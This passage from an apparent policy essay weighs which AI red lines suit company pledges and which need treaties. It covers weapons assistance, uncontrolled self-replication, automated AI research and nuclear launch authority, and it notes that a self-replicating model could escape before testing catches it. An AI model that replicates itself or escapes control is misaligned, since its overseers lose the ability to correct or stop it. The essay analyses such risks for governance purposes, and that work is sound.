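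| Uncontrolled self-replication | Only slightly | Partly, but an escape could come earlier | Agreement between states |
| Fully automated AI research | Very little | Only with access to the company's internal work | Agreement between states |
| AI authority over nuclear launches | No, because governments decide this | Testing a model doesn't settle it | Agreement between states |

The Global Call's sample red line on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit deploying a model that helps develop them. Its sample line on self-replication would prohibit both developing and deploying a model that can replicate itself. The organisers note that the United States and China have already agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

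### Does the sorting hold up?

A good objection is that weapons assistance is a collective problem too, because an attacker whom one company refuses can try another. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that models with freely downloadable weights were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Users need fewer than a hundred training examples to undo attempts to make such models forget dangerous knowledge. A company that keeps to its threshold may therefore delay the danger by only a few months.

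Those months are still valuable if governments use them to improve the screening of DNA orders or to stockpile medicines. But the division of red lines between company pledges and government rules has to change over time. A limit on weapons assistance suits a company pledge while the capability is rare. Once many developers have the capability, the limit needs government rules that also cover open models.

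A company can test its own model for self-replication, and it should make a pledge about self-replication too, since that would at least remove its own share of the risk. But the calculation above suggests that a limit on self-replication can't rely on company pledges.

A more serious problem is that governments also compete. If the two companies in the payoff table were the United States and China, each might still prefer to go ahead whatever the other did. A treaty changes this only if each side can see that the other is complying. The scientists in Beijing suggested that governments start by registering every training run above a certain size. This would give an international inspector a list to check, although the register would miss runs that a government hid or that fell below that size.

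The Global Call also cites the treaty banning landmines as a hopeful precedent, since smaller countries and campaigners achieved it without the largest military powers. The precedent is less helpful for automated AI research. A country that destroys its landmines makes its own fields safer even if others keep theirs, but if only countries other than the United States and China renounced automated research, the leading developers could continue, because those two control most of the world's computing power for AI. Neither is among the eighteen countries that Asianet Newsable lists as endorsing the Finnish and Norwegian call.
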